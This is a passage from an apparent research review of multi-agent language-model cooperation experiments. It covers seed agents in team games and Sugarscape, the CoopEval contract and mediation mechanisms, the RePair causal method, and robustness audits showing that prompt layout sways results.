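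In scenarios that the training had not covered, teams of five untrained agents cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. Teams with one seed did so in 62.2 per cent, and teams of five seeds in 95.6 per cent.

Part of the increase with one seed may come from its own vote. If five agents each independently vote to cooperate 36 per cent of the time, they produce a cooperative majority in about 25 per cent of rounds. Replacing one of them with an agent that always votes to cooperate raises this to about 45 per cent, even if it persuades no one. Three seeds are a majority by themselves, so the results for three or more provide little evidence about how seeds influence other agents.

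Larger teams provide better evidence of influence because a single vote matters less. In teams of 15, one seed raised cooperation from 52 to 100 per cent in a trade-war scenario and from 60 to 98 per cent in one about sharing computer chips. Each figure comes from five runs. In a public goods game without voting, untrained agents contributed about an eighth more when the group included one seed, and a quarter more when it included four.

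Hsing and colleagues attribute the effect to the seeds' arguments. When they limited a single seed to a bare recommendation, cooperation was 38 per cent instead of 62. But teams with three or four seeds restricted in this way reportedly cooperated in only 50 per cent of rounds, which is puzzling because three seeds that vote to cooperate should win every vote. The figure might be an average of a seeded team that always cooperated and an opposing team that never did. The reported joint score of zero would fit this explanation, but the rates for restricted seeds would then not be comparable with the others.

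Other tests support the claim that the content of the training mattered. Five agents with similar training on general reasoning problems cooperated in only 31 per cent of rounds, although that training used far fewer examples. A seed trained to argue for defection reduced cooperation in a team of Llama 3.1 8B agents from 62 to 13 per cent.

Some of the effect remained without the seeds. When the researchers replaced a single seed with an untrained agent after the team had settled into cooperation, the rate fell from 93 to 64 per cent. The remaining agents could still see the results of earlier rounds, so they may have continued a successful pattern without changing their general behaviour.

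### From the team game to a society

The researchers then put the trained model into a version of Sugarscape without further training. This is an unusually direct test of the report's question, because they had changed the model's tendency in one small game and could see what happened in a different, larger world.

In this version, 100 agents need both sugar and spice to stay alive. Each uses up one much faster than the other, so they depend on trade, but an agent can agree to a trade and then fail to deliver. The researchers compared a population in which every agent had the training with one in which none did. Agents in both populations had the same prompt, which described them as self-interested exploiters.

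| | Untrained population | Trained population |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Deaths from old age, not starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan (time steps) | 44.3 | 72.4 |
| Average wealth at death | 47.5 | 144.6 |

Both populations had the same world and prompt, so the training probably caused these large differences. But the training may have changed more than the model's willingness to cooperate, because the examples also taught it how to negotiate.

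Hsing and colleagues tested whether a few seeds can rescue a society of untrained agents, which the previous results do not show. They mixed seeds with untrained agents that had a neutral prompt. The table gives the percentage of encounters that ended in a trade.

| Share of seeds | Seed with untrained agent | Two untrained agents | Two untrained agents, steps 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 34.8% | 17.9% |
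| 20% | 82.9% | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| 40% | 78.4% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 76.1% | 38.2% | 55.3% |

Untrained agents usually completed trades with the trained seeds, but the seeds barely changed how untrained agents dealt with each other until seeds made up half the population. Even then, the improvement came late. The seeds in this test also had an altruistic prompt, so training alone may not explain their effect.

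Hsing and colleagues suggest that seeds work better in the team game because they address everyone at once, while in Sugarscape they meet one partner at a time. An untrained agent may have several failed trades before it meets a seed. Agents with five or fewer successful trades valued cooperation less at the end than at the start, while those with more than 20 valued it more. A developer who knew only how well a seed persuaded a team would therefore have overestimated its effect in Sugarscape.

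### Changing the rules

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the rules while keeping the same models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game about investing and sharing the returns, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. They prompted every model to maximise its own points.

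Each game had a basic version, played once, and versions with an added mechanism:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and they can see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: partners change every round, but players can see how their new partner has recently behaved. A fuller version adds the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation: players can hand their decision to a mediator, whose plan everyone knows in advance.
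- Contracts: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, every player proposed a plan and the group chose one by vote.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how a contract can work. Two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. If the players sign a contract under which a lone defector must give the cooperator 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so even a selfish player cooperates.

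Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players can sustain cooperation under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation. But universal defection is also stable under suitable strategies, so the theory does not predict which outcome a group will reach. The next table gives the average payoffs from matches among all the models, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. A model can score more than 1 under a contract because others pay it.

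| Rules | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | Qwen3 30B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
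| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

Contracts raised the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.80 without any change to the models. They also widened the differences between models. In the basic games, all except GPT-4o nearly always defected, so a developer could hardly have told them apart. Under contracts, their payoffs ranged from 0.56 to 1.14.

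GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the basic games, yet it earned the least under mediation and contracts. It sometimes recognised the best move but chose at random to "stay unpredictable". But payoffs in mixed groups don't directly measure cooperation. Claude, for example, scored low under contracts partly because it was too generous to players that defected.

Reputation worked worst because a good record did little to win cooperation. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. Their behaviour with a fixed partner would not have revealed this.

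The researchers also simulated what happens if users switch to the models that earn the most. The average payoff rose to at least 0.99 under repetition, mediation and contracts, and fell to 0.02 without a mechanism. Selection favoured selfish strategies in the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated, but it can evidently favour cooperation when the rules reward cooperation.

Training every member of a team raised cooperation from 25 to 96 per cent, and contracts recovered most of the possible gains from cooperation, so agents and rules can each make a large difference. We can't tell from these figures which matters more, because the games differ and we have no common unit for comparing a change in training with a change in rules. A useful next experiment would offer contracts to both trained and untrained agents. It would also need larger groups and a shared resource that can run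 out, since CoopEval has at most three players and no such resource.

### Changing what agents are told

Researchers can also change what they tell agents, as Piatti and colleagues did in 2024 when they told GovSim's agents the sustainable limit. This information may correct the agents' arithmetic or change their priorities, so researchers need a way to check how it affects the group.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, propose a method called RePair. The researchers first set up a world in which the relevant actions occur and the outcome has room to rise or fall. They then write a disposition as a single sentence, such as a preference for integrated neighbourhoods, and record in advance which way it should move the outcome. Next, they run the world with and without that sentence, keeping the model and everything else the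 same, and repeat this with other models and wordings. If $\sigma$ is +1 for a predicted increase and −1 for a predicted decrease, the average effect over $n$ such pairs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\,\bigl(Y_i^{\text{with}} - Y_i^{\text{without}}\bigr).$$

A positive result supports the prediction. Finally, the researchers read the record of each agent's actions to check whether the outcome changed for the expected reason.

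Liu and colleagues tested 23 sentences in four simulated worlds, which covered segregation, public goods, polarised groups and the spread of cooperation. For 12 of the sentences, the 90 per cent interval for the effect lay entirely on the predicted side of zero. If none of the sentences had an effect, we would expect about one such result. People can therefore often predict which way a disposition will move a simulated society, but the other 11 sentences had no clear effect in the predicted direction.

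The method also shows how much evidence such a claim needs. In the public goods world, the researchers ran 268 combinations of model and wording. Random samples of eight combinations always identified the sentence with the strongest effect, but samples of 40 agreed with the full data on whether each sentence had an effect only 80 per cent of the time. Different wordings of the same idea, dislike of inequality, moved contributions in opposite directions.

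The records of the agents' actions sometimes ruled out the proposed explanation. In the world about the spread of cooperation, some sentences changed contributions in the first period, before agents had seen what anyone else did, so imitation could not have caused that change.

### Changes that should not matter

Prompt wording can greatly change how a single model plays, so it could also change the results of these experiments. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should test for this before drawing conclusions, and that bolder claims need stricter tests. Researchers who use a simulation only to find ideas could run a few checks, while those who use it to recommend a policy should vary many design choices and test several models.

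Their main evidence comes from a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a model. Every agent had a persona that described it as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, and the researchers changed only the persona's layout. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a descriptive bulleted list than when it was a plain paragraph. The difference was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing the layout of the agents' memory had much smaller effects on GPT-5.2.

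A follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), compared these pairs with single agents that faced scripted opponents. The layout change moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against scripted opponents but by 75 points between two copies. Playing against a copy also increased the effect by 46 points for Claude and 29 points for Gemini, but reduced it by 9 points for DeepSeek.

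Reciprocity could explain the amplification, just as it magnifies small measurement errors. Suppose an agent cooperates 85 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and 5 per cent after its partner defects. Two copies playing each other will cooperate 25 per cent of the time in the long run. If a new prompt layout adds 10 points to both probabilities, that rate rises to 75 per cent. A prompt change that seems to have a small effect when agents are tested singly can therefore have a much larger one in a society.

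The follow-up also covers a simulated social network of 100 agents. When the researchers rewrote GPT-5.2's personas from bullet points to prose, agents chose the same type of action, such as posting or replying, 99.7 per cent of the time. But they chose the same target only 55 per cent of the time and interacted less with agents who shared their opinion, which the researchers would have missed if they had checked only the types of action.

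The audits do not always agree. In the earlier paper, GPT-5.2's network became more divided when agents saw more recommended posts, while the share of agents active in each round had no clear effect. The follow-up found the reverse, with an effect from the share of active agents but not from the number of posts. The two papers may have used different settings, but the reversal suggests that one audit isn't enough to show which choices are safe to ignore.

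Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, found more stable results when they repeated Flint Ashery and colleagues' naming game with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran eight versions of the simulation, 20 times each. Seven versions kept the original instruction to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. In these versions, the letter M won 30 to 55 per cent of runs, however the researchers presented the memory, paired the agents or handled unreadable answers. The eighth version addressed the model as a player. M won all 20 of its runs, and the agents agreed about three times as fast.

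Twenty runs are too few to rule out moderate effects among the first seven versions. The effect of changing the viewpoint is too large to be chance, and a researcher could easily make that change by accident. A partial test of single agents would also have given the wrong forecast, because the agents addressed as players leaned towards Q after two failed meetings in which they had switched letters, but their populations always settled on M.

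Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations. Another researcher would have had to guess, at least partly, at 77 per cent of the details about how prompts were built and answers interpreted. None of the papers fully specified its main request to the model. Many published results would therefore be hard to repeat exactly, even with access to the same model.

### What the world contributes

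In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) object to unstable prompts, but they also argue that researchers often put convincing characters in a network, let them talk and treat the result as a society. In their view, an agent can sound like a voter without making decisions like one. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to learn about people, but less so for a developer trying to forecast how AI agents will behave.

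Li and Tao's other argument, which applies to both, is that much of what happens in a society depends on what its members can see and do, and on which actions are rewarded. A social network's ranking system affects which posts people notice, and the order in which agents act can determine who gets a scarce resource. If a simulation has no ranking system, a researcher who wants to study a change in ranking can only describe it in the prompt, and may end up measuring how agents respond to the description. Li and Tao argue from general principles, but the CoopEval results support them, since the same models nearly always defected under one set of rules and mostly did well under another.

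Defenders of these simulations can reply that classical ones also depend on their assumptions. Changing one person's threshold can change the outcome in Granovetter's crowd model, but nobody concludes that threshold models are useless. Ye and colleagues accept that all methods are sensitive to something, but they answer that other fields have developed routine checks for this and that simulations with language models need their own.

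The reply works well for changes that are part of the theory. A threshold has a meaning in the theory, so a result that depends on it helps explain when crowds riot. Similarly, it is a finding if societies of language models cooperate only when agents meet the same partner again. But no theory of cooperation predicts that agents will defect because their instructions are in a bulleted list. A classical modeller can also vary a threshold step by step and map the results, whereas the possible wordings of a prompt have no natural order or obvious limit. RePair averages over many wordings, which reduces this problem if the chosen wordings are typical of those people would use.

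How much the problem matters depends on the forecast. When the prompt, model version and rules are fixed, researchers can measure a language model's response rule, as Flint and colleagues did for the naming game. A company that will deploy thousands of agents with one known prompt can test that prompt, and the results don't need to hold for other prompts. A claim about how cooperative a model is in general needs much broader evidence, because users will write prompts that nobody has tested.
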